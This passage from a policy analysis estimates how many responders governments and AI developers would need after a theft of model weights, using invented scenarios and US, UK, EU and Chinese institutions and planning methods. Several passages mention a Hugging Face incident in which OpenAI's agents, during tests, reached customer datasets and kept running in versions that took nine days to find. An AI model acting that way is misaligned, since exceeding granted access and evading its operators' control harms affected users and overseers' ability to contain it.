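### When the consequences need more people than the theft

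The developer does most of the work of responding to a theft, but much of the work of dealing with the consequences falls on organisations that had nothing to do with the model. If the stolen model is good at finding flaws in software, the software's maintainers have to fix those flaws, and hospitals and utilities have to install the fixes. A hospital may first have to find a time when it can safely switch a system off, and a utility may have to wait for scheduled maintenance.

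Even the Hugging Face incident created work for outsiders. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, yet Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. If 100,000 users each spent ten minutes on this, the total would be about 2,000 working days. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* also describes how outside researchers came across keys that were still publicly visible and worked with Hugging Face to remove them.

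The three invented cases illustrate how the balance of work can shift. The next table divides each case's peak number of responders among tasks. Both the totals and the division are assumptions.

| Work | Interrupted copying | Undisclosed possession by a state | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate, stop further loss and preserve evidence | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Identify the thief | 2 | 20 | 5 |
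| Notify authorities and handle legal and public questions | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| *Subtotal: the theft* | *18* | *41* | *35* |
| Assess what the model can do | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| Ask websites and cloud providers to remove copies | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Warn and help those at risk | 0 | 10 | 120 |
| *Subtotal: the consequences* | *2* | *19* | *165* |
| **Total** | **20** | **60** | **200** |

If the developer interrupts the copying, nearly all the work is technical, and nobody needs to warn outside organizations such as hospitals. Engineers check that the thief did not get a usable copy by another route, and two evaluators consider whether the part the thief did get is of any use.

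If a state secretly holds a complete copy of the weights, the largest group of responders tries to find out who has it and what they are doing with it. These are mostly intelligence staff, and the developer could not replace them with its own engineers. Only ten people warn possible targets, partly because a broad warning could reveal how the government found out.

In the public release, more than four-fifths of the responders deal with consequences. If the government wants to reach 2,400 hospitals, utilities and software maintainers within five days, and each needs two hours of help, the work takes 4,800 hours. One person working eight hours a day provides 40 hours in that time, so the job requires 120 people. The 30 people requesting takedowns would be enough if 300 new copies appeared each day and each person could handle ten a day.

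These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Allowing ten days instead of five would halve the 120, and doubling the number of organisations would raise the total from 200 to 320. If openly available models could already do everything the stolen one can, there might be hardly anyone new to warn, and the total could fall to about 80.

The figure of 200 also excludes staff at the organisations at risk. If each of the 2,400 organisations spent two person-days on checks and repairs during the same five days, that would occupy another 960 people, nearly five times as many as the official response.

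Some protective work would stay slow however many people joined in. Suppose the model exposes 50 flaws in a program with one volunteer maintainer, who can fix two a week. The last fix would arrive after 25 weeks, and the 120 people phoning hospitals could not speed this up unless some of them could write and test the repairs.

Peak numbers also don't measure how long a response lasts. The public release would use about 23 person-years of work if it kept all 200 people busy for six weeks, but the state case would use 60 if it kept 60 people busy for a year.

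## What response capacity do governments and AI firms have now?

The US and UK each have a cybersecurity agency that responds to attacks of every kind and a much smaller institute that tests AI models. A theft of model weights would probably involve both bodies. Most of the latest figures cover everything these bodies do, so they don't show how many people could start work on a theft immediately.

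| Body | Latest figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA (US) | 2,389 staff, with more than 200 hires announced later | January and November 2026 | All work |
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI (US) | $10 million a year | November 2026 | All work, mainly testing models |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | 337 incidents supported | Year to August 2026 | Response to cyber incidents of every kind |
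| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80 million a year, inferred from the CAISSI figure | November 2026 | All work |

### CISA and the FBI

CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, leads civilian cyber defence in the US. The last total it provided was 2,389 employees in January 2026, according to MeriTalk, and its acting director later told Congress that the number had fallen. Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* gives a figure of about 2,200 for June. This figure is weak evidence because the same article describes a target of 2,800 as a reduction, even though 2,800 is higher than 2,200.

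CISA is now hiring. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that about 250 prospective employees were awaiting clearance in September and that the agency was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. On 25 November, the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 "mission-critical personnel" and expected to add over 400 more in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. CISA now has about 2,400 people and is heading for 2,800, assuming that the June figure is right, that all the hires came after it and that nobody else has left. In January 2025 it had nearly 1,000 more people than it has now, according to Senate hearing figures reported in MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.

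The budget figures for CISA are confusing because they count positions rather than employees. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 would eliminate 867 positions and leave 2,865, which is still more than the number of people CISA employs. The cut apparently starts from the earlier total of 3,732 positions given in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, and hundreds of those were empty. The reported funding cuts also vary. The Next Web's *Trump’s FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* says the widely reported cut of $707 million shrinks to about $360 million after transfers and new hires, while Cybersecurity Dive reports an overall reduction of $386 million. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026)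 reports that total funding would fall from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion.

These totals don't measure response capacity. Of the 867 positions, 300 would be of little use after a theft of model weights, because they are in chemical plant inspection (223), bombing prevention and school safety (63), and election security (14). The closest figure to a measure of response capacity in Cybersecurity Dive's account is a $15.2 million cut to the part of CISA that handles threat hunting, capacity building and vulnerability management, but the account gives no headcount for that part.

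If someone published the weights, CISA's regional staff might matter more than its threat hunters. In the hypothetical public-release case, 120 of the 200 responders warn and help organisations such as hospitals and utilities. CISA's field advisers already do similar work, but the budget request would cut 71 of them while adding 53 state coordinators, 50 of them junior.

CISA can issue warnings. Senator Elissa Slotkin told the November hearing that the agency had found a threat to water systems in July and briefed the states on it. It is unclear how much of this work the agency could do at once. In August, five Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, to investigate the staff cuts. They wrote that "little is known" about the effect on CISA's services (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). Their question is fair, although they have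 a political interest in the answer.

The FBI would investigate a theft as a crime. The White House's November release mentions an FBI Cyber Division programme to help organisations improve their defences, but MeriTalk's summary gives no staffing figure for the division. A planner would need to know how many agents and analysts could leave other cases to work on the theft.

### The institutes that test models

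The US institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department and evaluates the abilities and safety of advanced models. If a model were stolen, it could help work out what the thief could do with it.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies about $80 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither budget is for incident response. To respond to an incident, both institutes would have to take evaluators off their normal testing, perhaps just as a developer was about to release a new model.

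CAISSI is small, by a rough calculation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that each employee costs $342,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, so $10 million would pay for 29 people and leave almost nothing for computing. The hypothetical public release would need 15 evaluators, about half of that staff.

CNAS wants CAISI to have $59.2 million a year and 100 employees, including ten cyber experts, ten biology experts and ten information security specialists. The appendix lists what each post would cost, but doesn't explain why the centre needs ten cyber experts instead of five or 20. The budget is reasonable for an evaluation centre, but it isn't based on the work an incident would create.

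In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre now has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, ABC News reports. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. The move might speed up a response by bringing them closer to decision-makers, but it adds no evaluators.

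### The UK's caseload

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has the best figures on actual response work. Its incident management team received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks between 1 September 2025 and 31 August 2026, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that the NCSC supported 337 of these cases, 80 of them nationally significant. That is about one new supported case a day, and a nationally significant one every four or five days.

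To estimate capacity from this caseload, planners would also need to know how many people worked on each case and for how long. If the average case occupied three people for two weeks, the 337 cases would have kept about 39 people busy all year. If it occupied five people for four weeks, they would have kept about 130 busy. The hypothetical theft by a state needs 60 people. If all 60 came from this team, the theft would require more people than the entire normal caseload under the first assumption, and less than half as many under the second.

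Responders may have less spare capacity in future. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The new funding described in the article is mainly for preventing attacks. It includes £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a system of automated defences, and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities. Both could reduce the number of ordinary incidents and free some responders, but neither funds a team to deal with stolen model weights.

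### What US and UK assessments found missing

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, CNAS, November 2025) assesses US readiness. It credits the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan with improving information sharing, but its main criticism is that the plan has no mechanism for changing policy quickly when officials learn that a model is dangerous. It recommends written plans that list the powers available in each scenario, regular exercises with AI companies, and a permanent body to review incidents.

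The US already had some capacity to respond to cyber incidents. Since 2016, a Cyber Response Group has brought together senior officials from across the government, and it can set up a dedicated team for a major incident, as it did after the SolarWinds breach in 2020. CISA ran two AI exercises in 2024, the first of which included the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. But the National Cyber Incident Response Plan dated from 2016, and a draft update from late 2024 was still not final in November 2025.

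Emergency powers are a bigger problem than coordination. Egan and colleagues describe several emergency powers the government could use, and the last column of the table below applies them to a theft of model weights.

| US power | What it allows | Problem in a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can declare an emergency and restrict international transactions | The threat must come at least substantially from abroad, and responders may not yet know who the thief is |
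| Defense Production Act | The president can direct domestic industries | Its key authorities had expired as of 1 November 2025 |
| CISA emergency directives | CISA can make federal civilian agencies act within hours or days | They do not bind private companies, except for systems run on the government's behalf |

The earlier example set a target of shutting down a thief's accounts at ten cloud providers within six hours. CISA's directives could not make a cloud provider cut off a private customer, though they could make federal departments disconnect from a hacked supplier. The economic powers act might work against a foreign customer. The Commerce Department has proposed a rule under the act that would make cloud providers verify who their foreign customers are. Until such a rule is in force, responders might have to find out who is renting the computers before they know whether the act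 applies.

The capacity to learn from incidents was also limited. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and company experts, had completed only three major investigations since 2021, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The board could not compel companies to hand over information. Egan and colleagues want a full-time equivalent for AI that could. The Hugging Face incident supports their case, because the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI for access to the evidence and for free computing.

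The US government has reorganised since then, but much of the change concerns who reports to whom. CNA reports that President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. The White House is moving its cyber teams under the National Security Council and Homeland Security Council. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that CISA was setting up a new structure for working with industry in September. Leading AI companies also agreed to a voluntary safety pact that month, but ABC News reports that the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. Clearer leadership could save hours in a crisis, but it cannot replace a legal power to give orders to a company.

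In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, concluded that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. The think tank called the existing safeguards "imperfect and fragile" because they depended heavily on voluntary promises from AI companies.

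The centre recommended legislation that would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models during an emergency. It also recommended mandatory incident reports and regular readiness tests with leading developers. Restricting access would help if someone were misusing a model through the developer's service, but it would help much less if the model had been stolen, because the thief would no longer need the service. The powers to demand information and direct a company would be more useful after a theft, because the government could demand the developer's logs.

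The closest change since then is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which techUK describes as the biggest update to UK cyber regulation in years. The bill would cover new sectors and give the government powers to act, but it had not become law when techUK wrote about it in November 2026. As a general cyber law, it would fill this gap only if its powers extended to AI developers.

### Who must report a theft, and who must act on the report?

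California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers the theft of model weights only if death or injury results. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours in an emergency.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). That is much shorter than 15 days. For a quiet theft, though, the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. If New York's definition also required someone to be hurt, a developer might never have to report that a state secretly held a stolen copy of its model.

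The European rules are broader. Article 55 of the EU AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category based on a model's size and capability. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, but a provider that does not sign it must show equivalent compliance another way. Zhang and colleagues list a two-day deadline for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, in addition to the five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company to delay. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but weight theft falls under the rules for models.

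Reporting requirements in Europe and California differ widely across the three invented cases. If a government secretly copied a model, the developer would have to report it in Europe within five days of finding out, but might not have to report it in California. A public release would also count as a breach in Europe, but SB 53 would not require a report in California until the model had contributed to an injury. Interrupted copying is harder to classify because a partial theft may not be serious enough to count.

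The deadlines that Zhang and colleagues describe all apply to developers, and none requires the agency that receives a report to act by a certain time or to have staff who can do so. Zhang and colleagues write that California's 24-hour rule enables the state to respond rapidly, but this is true only if someone is ready to respond. A developer could report an emergency on Saturday morning, within its deadline, and no one might read the report until Monday.

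The agency that receives an incident report also needs the right kind of capacity to act on it. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which is well placed to warn hospitals but would have to pass a report quickly to federal agencies to trace a foreign intelligence service. CISA was still finalising its own incident-reporting regulation in September 2026, according to Geller.

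A law could address this by also setting deadlines for the agency that receives the report, such as one hour to acknowledge it and six hours to have a technical team in contact with the developer. The agency would then have to work out how many people it needs on duty.

### China's emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as areas that need monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. They may be right, but the listing does not show how many people or how much money the government has assigned to the problem.

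TC260, a national standards committee, issued more detailed guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. They follow the four stages of China's emergency response law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

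The severity levels could help with planning, because an agency can assign a team of a certain size to each level, but Zhang and colleagues don't report any team sizes. Under the guidelines, AI companies should prepare before an emergency, act quickly during it and review their response afterwards, which leaves much of the work to them.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024. They promised, among other things, to set up ways to manage security vulnerabilities and fix them promptly. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's mechanisms for emergency preparedness underdeveloped, and they note that most current rules address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Their proposals focus mainly on preventing a catastrophe rather than responding to one.

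China's main advantage may be the existing emergency system that its plan belongs to. China has used the same four stages for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health emergencies, so officials would not have to invent a chain of command for AI. It is unclear whether they could find engineers who understand stolen model weights.

### What developers have disclosed

Egan and colleagues point out that AI developers and cloud providers will probably be among the first to detect an incident. The developer's own team therefore matters more than any government agency in the first hours of a theft.

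Developers' published safety frameworks are a poor guide to the size of their response teams. Zhang and colleagues describe these documents as explaining how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what precautions it takes when a model crosses a threshold. A company could explain both without disclosing how many responders it has, how it chose that number or which outside firms it could call. California's law requires large developers to publish such a framework, and the EU code commits developers to having one.

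Evidence from exercises and real incidents is limited, but planners can learn more from it than from a headcount. OpenAI took part in CISA's first AI exercise in June 2024. Two years later, its on-call staff investigated warnings before the Hugging Face incident but did not stop the tests that led to it. The company then needed nine days to find every running version of the model family mainly responsible. These events show how OpenAI's team performed, but not how large it is.

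To estimate what the industry could contribute, a government would have to ask each developer how many responders it can reach at night, how long they take to disconnect the servers that hold the model weights, and what went wrong in its last exercise. It should also ask which outside investigators, if any, the developer has on contract. If several developers rely on the same firm, adding up their contracts would count the same people more than once, and a flaw in a shared supplier could make all of those developers need the firm at the same time.

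## How do governments turn scenarios into capacity targets?

The US and UK governments both prepare for emergencies by describing a severe but believable event and asking what responders would have to do. The US then sets numerical targets. In the UK, departments score each risk for likelihood and impact, and officials separately check the country's response capabilities. Neither government appears to have published a target for the theft of model weights, but planners could set one by following the same steps.

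### The US method

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates disaster response in the US. States, urban areas and tribes that want certain FEMA grants have to complete a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, or THIRA. They choose the threats that would strain them most, estimate the impact of each one, and set capability targets. They then complete a Stakeholder Preparedness Review, which compares the targets with what they can do now.

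Suppose a county chooses a flood scenario and estimates that 5,000 people would need shelter. It sets a target of sheltering 5,000 people within 24 hours. If it has only 3,000 beds, it is 2,000 short and can plan to buy more or borrow them from a neighbouring county.

Communities repeat the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) every three years, according to Bay Area UASI, a regional security programme around San Francisco. The preparedness review is due by 31 December each year, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA)*.

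In 2019, FEMA applied the method nationwide to find out which events would most challenge the country and what capabilities it would need to manage them (FEMA, 2019).

| Step | What FEMA did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List the threats | Reviewed 55 sources and worked with 43 federal offices and programmes | 59 threats and hazards |
| Choose the hardest | Asked experts which would most strain the country's capabilities | Nine scenarios, covering six threats and hazards |
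| Estimate the impacts | Searched response plans, past disasters and a catalogue of 216 models and tools | Estimates in 29 standard units, such as deaths or people needing shelter |
| Set the targets | Wrote standard sentences for the most important tasks | 22 targets |

FEMA set no minimum likelihood for scenarios. It explained that many realistic scenarios lack authoritative likelihood figures, so it relied on experts to balance likelihood against consequences. This approach would suit theft of model weights, where the record is consistent with anything from no thefts to several a year. But FEMA acknowledged that likelihood still matters for spending. A target shows how much capacity an event would need, and someone still has to decide whether the event is probable enough to justify the cost.

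When FEMA found no modelling data for a catastrophic incident, it used a similar incident that had some. This rule would cause more trouble, because there is no established way to estimate how many hospitals a stolen AI model would endanger. Planners who followed it might plan for an ordinary cyberattack instead and leave out work that only a theft creates, such as finding and removing copies of the model.

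The public version of the 2019 assessment has no cyber scenario. It describes seven natural incidents (two earthquakes, three hurricanes, a pandemic and severe space weather), and FEMA withheld the other two scenarios as too sensitive. At least one of those two must have a human cause, because FEMA said its nine scenarios included human-caused incidents. It could be a cyberattack, but the public version doesn't confirm that.

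Some states include a cyberattack in their scenarios. *Washington State Exercise Ideas* (Hann, 2021) lists one among the exercise scenarios that Washington developed alongside its THIRA. *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (CISA, 2023), developed with FEMA, says that emergency managers cannot feasibly list every cyber incident they might face. It recommends identifying critical services and working out how each one depends on computers. The same approach would work for a stolen model, since a planner can count the hospitals and water companies in a region without knowing which software flaw the thief will use.

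### Targets with the numbers missing

FEMA's targets follow the usual form of an action, a quantity and a time limit, with the quantity taken from the estimated impact. One of the 2019 targets is to restore a number of damaged health and social service facilities within a certain time of an incident, but the published version leaves both numbers blank.

When FEMA published the document, it had collected some impact figures, such as 48 million people needing outpatient care in a pandemic, but was still working on the time limits with other agencies. The national exercise is therefore more useful as a guide to writing a target than to choosing the numbers, which it does poorly. The time limit is probably the harder choice, because planners can use a disaster model to estimate how many people will need care, but not to decide how long they should have to wait.

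FEMA also added the demands of other disasters to those of each scenario. In 2017, three major hurricanes struck the US and its Caribbean territories within about a month, and FEMA coordinated more than 31,000 staff across those disasters and the California wildfires. It concluded that the country needs more capacity than a single worst-case incident would require. For the 2019 exercise, it added the impacts of real floods, hurricanes and fires wherever the response to them would overlap with the response to the imagined catastrophe.

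In other respects FEMA probably underestimated the demand, because it counted immediate local impacts and left out effects that spread across the country, such as broken supply chains. That omission would matter even more in planning for the theft of a model that finds software flaws, since organisations in every state may run the same software.

### How well the method works, and whether it still runs

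FEMA asked researchers at RAND to review the THIRA together with a related assessment of natural hazards. Their report, *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management* (Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues, 2024), draws on interviews and listening sessions with 259 people. FEMA staff told the researchers that many jurisdictions supply solid data, but that a significant proportion guess or even manipulate theirs. The average state in the sample spent more than 2,000 hours a year on the two assessments, about one full-time employee's work.

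Respondents to a survey about the preparedness review generally reported using the THIRA for plans and exercises, but state and local officials often said in interviews that they used it only to obtain grants. If the interviews are more accurate, some targets exist mainly to support grant applications. Jurisdictions may also have a financial reason to report large gaps.

Barnosky and colleagues point out that FEMA did not intend either assessment to anticipate events that differ from historical conditions. This is the most serious limitation for AI incidents. Planners can manage it for floods by adjusting old records using climate projections, but they have no confirmed case of the theft of a leading developer's unreleased weights to start from.

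The programme was still running in late 2024. FEMA (2022) described the first national version of the preparedness review, which measures capabilities against the national targets. In October 2024, FEMA discussed possible changes with state emergency managers (*HIRA/THIRA Listening Session*, 2024), but it is unclear whether the agency adopted them or whether the programme still has the same form.

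### How the choice of scenarios shapes the targets

The US was turning scenarios into capability targets before the THIRA existed. In the mid-2000s, federal planners wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios. The Department of Homeland Security used them to produce its 2007 Target Capabilities List, which set out what the country should be able to do.

The first scenario was the explosion of an improvised nuclear device in a large city. Its consequences included hundreds of thousands of casualties and 100,000 people seeking shelter, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Adapting Community Call Centers for Crisis Support*. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 of the 15 scenarios as related to terrorism and argues that this skewed the capabilities list towards terrorism and away from other threats.

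The skew probably mattered more for specialised capabilities than for general ones. A shelter built for people fleeing a nuclear explosion is also useful after a hurricane, but a team trained to measure radiation is not. Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the US for keeping the same scenarios after the threats changed. The THIRA partly addresses both problems because each community chooses which threats to assess and reviews them regularly.

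Planners could make the same mistake with AI. If 12 of their 15 scenarios were secret thefts by foreign states, the resulting plan would have plenty of intelligence analysts and hardly anyone to help hospitals after a public release. The plan as a whole would be lopsided even if each target were reasonable for its scenario.

### The UK method

The UK government assesses the most serious risks to the country in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Each risk has a lead department, such as the health department for a pandemic. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the department assesses the risk's likelihood and impact, and expert panels review the result.

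Departments score a reasonable worst case for each risk. This scenario is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen, according to the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method. The likelihood score is for the worst case itself, so a high score for a cyberattack would mean that a severe attack is likely, not just that some attack is.

Likelihood and impact each get a score from 1 to 5. In one scenario in the 2026 register, an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and causes a disruption that takes months to repair. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, its likelihood is 5–25% and its impact is "moderate", which allows for up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

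These scores help ministers compare a cyberattack with a flood, but they don't show how many responders either one needs. A theft that has harmed nobody yet could score low for impact while keeping 60 people busy for a year. To work out a staffing target, planners would still have to break the scenario into tasks, estimate the size of each, and set deadlines, as the US method requires.

### Where weight theft falls in the UK system

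Mengesha and colleagues argue that the UK assessment is badly suited to advanced AI because it excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those less likely than one in 100,000 years. The Cabinet Office gives the horizon as two to five years. The horizon evidently varies, since the National Audit Office reports that the government's estimate for severe space weather covers five years.

The likelihood floor should not exclude weight theft. The rough estimates from the clean public record were 0.02 to 0.04 thefts per developer per year, thousands of times higher than the floor. Those estimates depend on debatable assumptions, but a planner would need extraordinary confidence in developers' security to put the true rate below one theft in 100,000 years.

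The time horizon matters more. At 0.02 thefts per developer per year, the chance of at least one theft among six developers is about 21% over two years and 45% over five. The two-year figure would fall within the register's 5–25% band, while the five-year figure would be well above it. Both figures cover thefts of any kind, so a particular worst case would be less likely.

A more basic obstacle is that the UK treats AI as a chronic risk, one that develops gradually, while the register mainly covers acute risks, which are sudden emergencies. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The Cabinet Office's July report still discusses AI and its effects on jobs and social trust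 under longer-term challenges.

Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for its effect on jobs, which may take years to appear, but much less sense for the theft of model weights, which can start and finish in one night. A theft could perhaps come under one of the register's cyber risks, but those entries describe damage to services such as water and policing, and a theft may leave every service working normally.

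The UK also runs a National Capabilities Assessment, which starts with capabilities instead of risks and tests how well the whole government could respond to emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues report that the 2026 assessment covered all 23 UK response capabilities and that a red team challenged the results for the first time. The Cabinet Office led the work, with support from the Government Office for Science.

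Mengesha and colleagues call this assessment the UK's only active route for preparing for sudden AI emergencies. They want to supply it with a wide range of AI scenarios, but they found that no one has been assigned to work out which capabilities AI emergencies require across government. A department could therefore reasonably assume that another department was responsible for cutting off a thief's rented computers.

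### Two model targets for a public release

FEMA's form can produce targets for the invented case in which someone publishes stolen weights and the response needs 200 people at its peak. The targets below cover two of the tasks:

- Within 12 hours of a confirmed release, suspend access to the stolen model at 10 cloud providers.
- Within five days of a confirmed release, give direct help to 2,400 hospitals, utilities and software maintainers.

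The numbers in these sentences have different origins, and more numbers are needed to turn them into staff.

| Number | First target | Second target | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the job | 10 providers | 2,400 organisations | The scenario |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 5 days | The planner's judgement of how much delay is acceptable |
| Work per case | 3 people for 2 hours | 1 person for 2 hours | An estimate that an exercise could check |
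| Staff needed | 6 | 120 | Calculated from the rows above |

For the first target, a team of three can deal with six providers in 12 hours, so two teams are enough. Their members could come from the 30 people who handle copies in the public-release case, because the first suspensions happen before the daily flow of new copies peaks. The second target needs the same 120 people as the original case.

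The six-hour deadline used earlier would raise the staff needed for the first target from six people to 12. A 24-hour deadline would still require six, because a team cannot work for 24 hours without a break. If each team works one 12-hour shift a day, the agency still needs two teams. It could reduce staff only by allowing more than a day or by processing each provider faster.

The scenario's numbers are also less reliable than they look. The figure of 2,400 organisations is invented, whereas hurricane planners can estimate the number of damaged homes from maps and models of past storms. A real planner could improve on the figure by counting the hospitals and utilities that run vulnerable software, but would still have to guess which flaws the AI model could find.

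The form also leaves out legal authority, and without it cloud providers could refuse to act. The first target should therefore come with a legal requirement, such as a signed agreement with each provider or a law that lets the agency give orders.

### What the agency can afford

A published target may be lower than the estimated need. The Minnesota department describes a target as the level of capability a jurisdiction plans to reach and sustain, so the jurisdiction can consider its budget when setting one.

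Suppose an agency can pay for only 60 people to help organisations after a public release. It could lower its target to 1,200 organisations in five days, or keep the target at 2,400 and allow ten days. The first option leaves half the organisations without direct help, at least at first, while the second reaches them all but makes some wait up to ten days. The better choice depends on how quickly attackers start using the model and whether a few hospitals are in much greater danger than the rest.

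The choice of target also changes the gap the agency reports. If it has 40 people now, it can help 800 organisations in five days. Against the affordable target of 1,200, the gap is 400 organisations, or 20 people. Against the 2,400 in the scenario, the gap is 1,600 organisations, or 80 people. Publishing only the smaller gap would make the agency look much better prepared for the scenario than it is.

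FEMA designed its national assessment to avoid this problem by comparing the capacity that communities plan to build with the capacity a catastrophe would require. A plan for weight theft should also show both figures. Legislators could then see that they are accepting a shortfall of 60 people, even if the agency meets its own target.

### Combining the three cases

These two targets fit only the public release scenario. If the developer interrupts the copying, there are no providers to contact and no outside organisations to help, so both targets would be zero even though the response needs 20 people. Planners would need other targets for that case, such as a time limit for finding out what the thief took.

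FEMA looks for the most demanding scenario for each target instead of choosing one scenario for the whole plan. Applying this to the earlier division of staff gives 15 people to investigate, 20 to identify the thief, 15 for legal and public questions, 15 to assess the model, 30 to remove copies and 120 to help those at risk. The total is 215, which is 15 more than the largest of the three cases needs. The extra 15 are all for identifying the thief, which needs 20 people when a state secretly holds the weights but only five after a public release.

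Allowing for concurrent incidents, as FEMA does, would add far more. The UK's ordinary cyber caseload might occupy about 39 or about 130 people, depending on how long each case takes. If the same team also had to handle a theft, it would need 254 or 345 people. The time responders already spend on ordinary incidents would therefore affect the target much more than whether the scenarios are combined, and a government could get that figure from its own records.

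## Can one worst case determine how much capacity to hold?

Worst-case sizing means choosing one severe event and holding enough capacity to deal with it. In the three-case example, a planner who treats public release as the worst case would hold 200 responders. The approach has experienced defenders and works well for identifying capabilities that a government lacks. It works much less well for deciding how many responders to hold, because the number depends on how severe an event the planner imagines. Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem for weight theft either, since small changes in them can more than triple the number of responders.

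### The case for planning for the worst

Fugate (2017), a former head of FEMA, criticises planners who prepare for the most likely event and hope that nothing worse happens. He writes that this works most of the time, "until it fails". He argues that past events don't always show the maximum risk, and that governments should plan for the worst credible event even if it is more than they can handle now. A planner who relied only on past events would keep no staff in reserve for the theft of a leading developer's unreleased weights, because no one has confirmed such a theft.

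FEMA adopted this idea as "maximum of maximums" planning, a name it took from weather modelling. Lahey's *Maximum of Maximums* gives the example of a category-five hurricane striking Miami, which could leave five million people in urgent need of shelter. FEMA therefore began working towards shelter for five million, a goal it could set without estimating how likely such a hurricane was.

Planning for one worst case doesn't require estimating its probability. That is its main attraction for weight theft, where experts have little basis for an estimate. The approach also appeals to some critics of British planning. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, which examined the country's pandemic preparations, concludes that planners should rely less on likelihood. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the Inquiry that very unlikely events with huge impacts will still have huge impacts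 if they occur.

Planning for a severe scenario also shows where authority is missing. An agency that plans only for interrupted copying might discover that the developer's engineers need faster permission to disconnect a server. If it also plans for a public release, it has to ask who can order a cloud provider to suspend a customer, and it may find that nobody has that authority.

Worst-case planning also makes it harder to plan around an optimistic scenario. An agency with 20 responders has an obvious reason to choose a scenario that needs 20. This worry is realistic, given the manipulated data that FEMA staff described to Barnosky and colleagues. If everyone must plan for the worst credible case, the agency at least has to explain why it left out public release.

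Finally, a single severe case gives agencies a common number to plan for. Without one, a health department might prepare to help 100 hospitals while CISA prepares to help 2,400 organisations. FEMA describes its National Capability Targets as a shared vision of what the whole country, including companies and charities, would need for its most catastrophic threats. British officials also use worst cases to compare risks, and departments score each agreed scenario in a standard spreadsheet, according to a method document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

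### Where does the worst case stop?

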